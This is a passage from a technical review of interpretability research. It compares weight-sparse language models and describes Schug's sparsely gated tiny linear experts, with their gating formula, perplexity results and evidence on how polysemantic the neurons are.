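The two models trained on stories provide the fairest comparison, because they share an architecture and training text. Sparsity raised the share of nonzero weights with a reliable description about sixfold, but over 90% still had none. Part of the difference between the models may be due to measurement, since a single weight in a dense model usually has so little effect that noise can hide it. A description could also count as reliable while listing two unrelated contexts, so a weight with a reliable description doesn't necessarily have one role.

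Weight-sparse models are very inefficient to train and run. For a fixed total number of parameters, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider it unlikely that such models will ever match the best dense ones. They also have preliminary results from training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps between their activations, so that the sparse model could help explain the dense one.

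### Selecting a few linear neurons

Cleaner neurons would be much more attractive if they came with an architecture that people wanted anyway. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, replaces the MLP layer with a large pool of neurons that have no nonlinearity. A gating network scores all of them for each token and selects eight, and the layer computes

$$\text{output} = \sum_{i\,\text{selected}} g_i\, w^{\text{out}}_i\,(w^{\text{in}}_i \cdot x)$$

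where $g_i$ is the score of neuron $i$. The full layer adds up several such sums, each with its own pool. Once the gating network has made its selection and set the scores, the rest of the calculation is linear, so one can write down exactly what the layer does to a given token.

Schug tested the layer in language models of up to 4 billion parameters and reports lower perplexity than standard MLP layers for the same amount of computation. Adding a nonlinearity such as ReLU or GeLU to the neurons worsened perplexity from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1 in models with 1.2 billion parameters.

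The evidence on interpretability comes from a four-layer model trained on short children's stories. Schug compared the sets of neurons that the gating network selected for different tokens. The set for "dog" resembled those for other animals, and the set for the name "Max" resembled those for other names. For some words, such as "wore", even the closest matches had no obvious connection. He also replaced the gating scores in sentences like "The turtle was" with those from a sentence about a different noun. This shifted the prediction only moderately towards the other noun's adjective.

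Schug did not measure how many roles each neuron has, and similar words could select similar sets of neurons even if every neuron had mixed roles. A pool of 1,000 neurons has about $2 \times 10^{19}$ different sets of eight, so the model could still use superposition, representing very many contexts by reusing the same neurons in different combinations.

There is some evidence that selecting fewer neurons reduces mixing. Schug cites work by Herbst and colleagues on mixture-of-experts models, which divide the MLP layer into blocks called experts and use only some of them for each token. Neurons tended to be less polysemantic in models that used a smaller share of their experts at a time. This is compatible with Bricken and colleagues' finding that neurons can remain mixed even when only one is active at a time, because mixing can decrease without disappearing.
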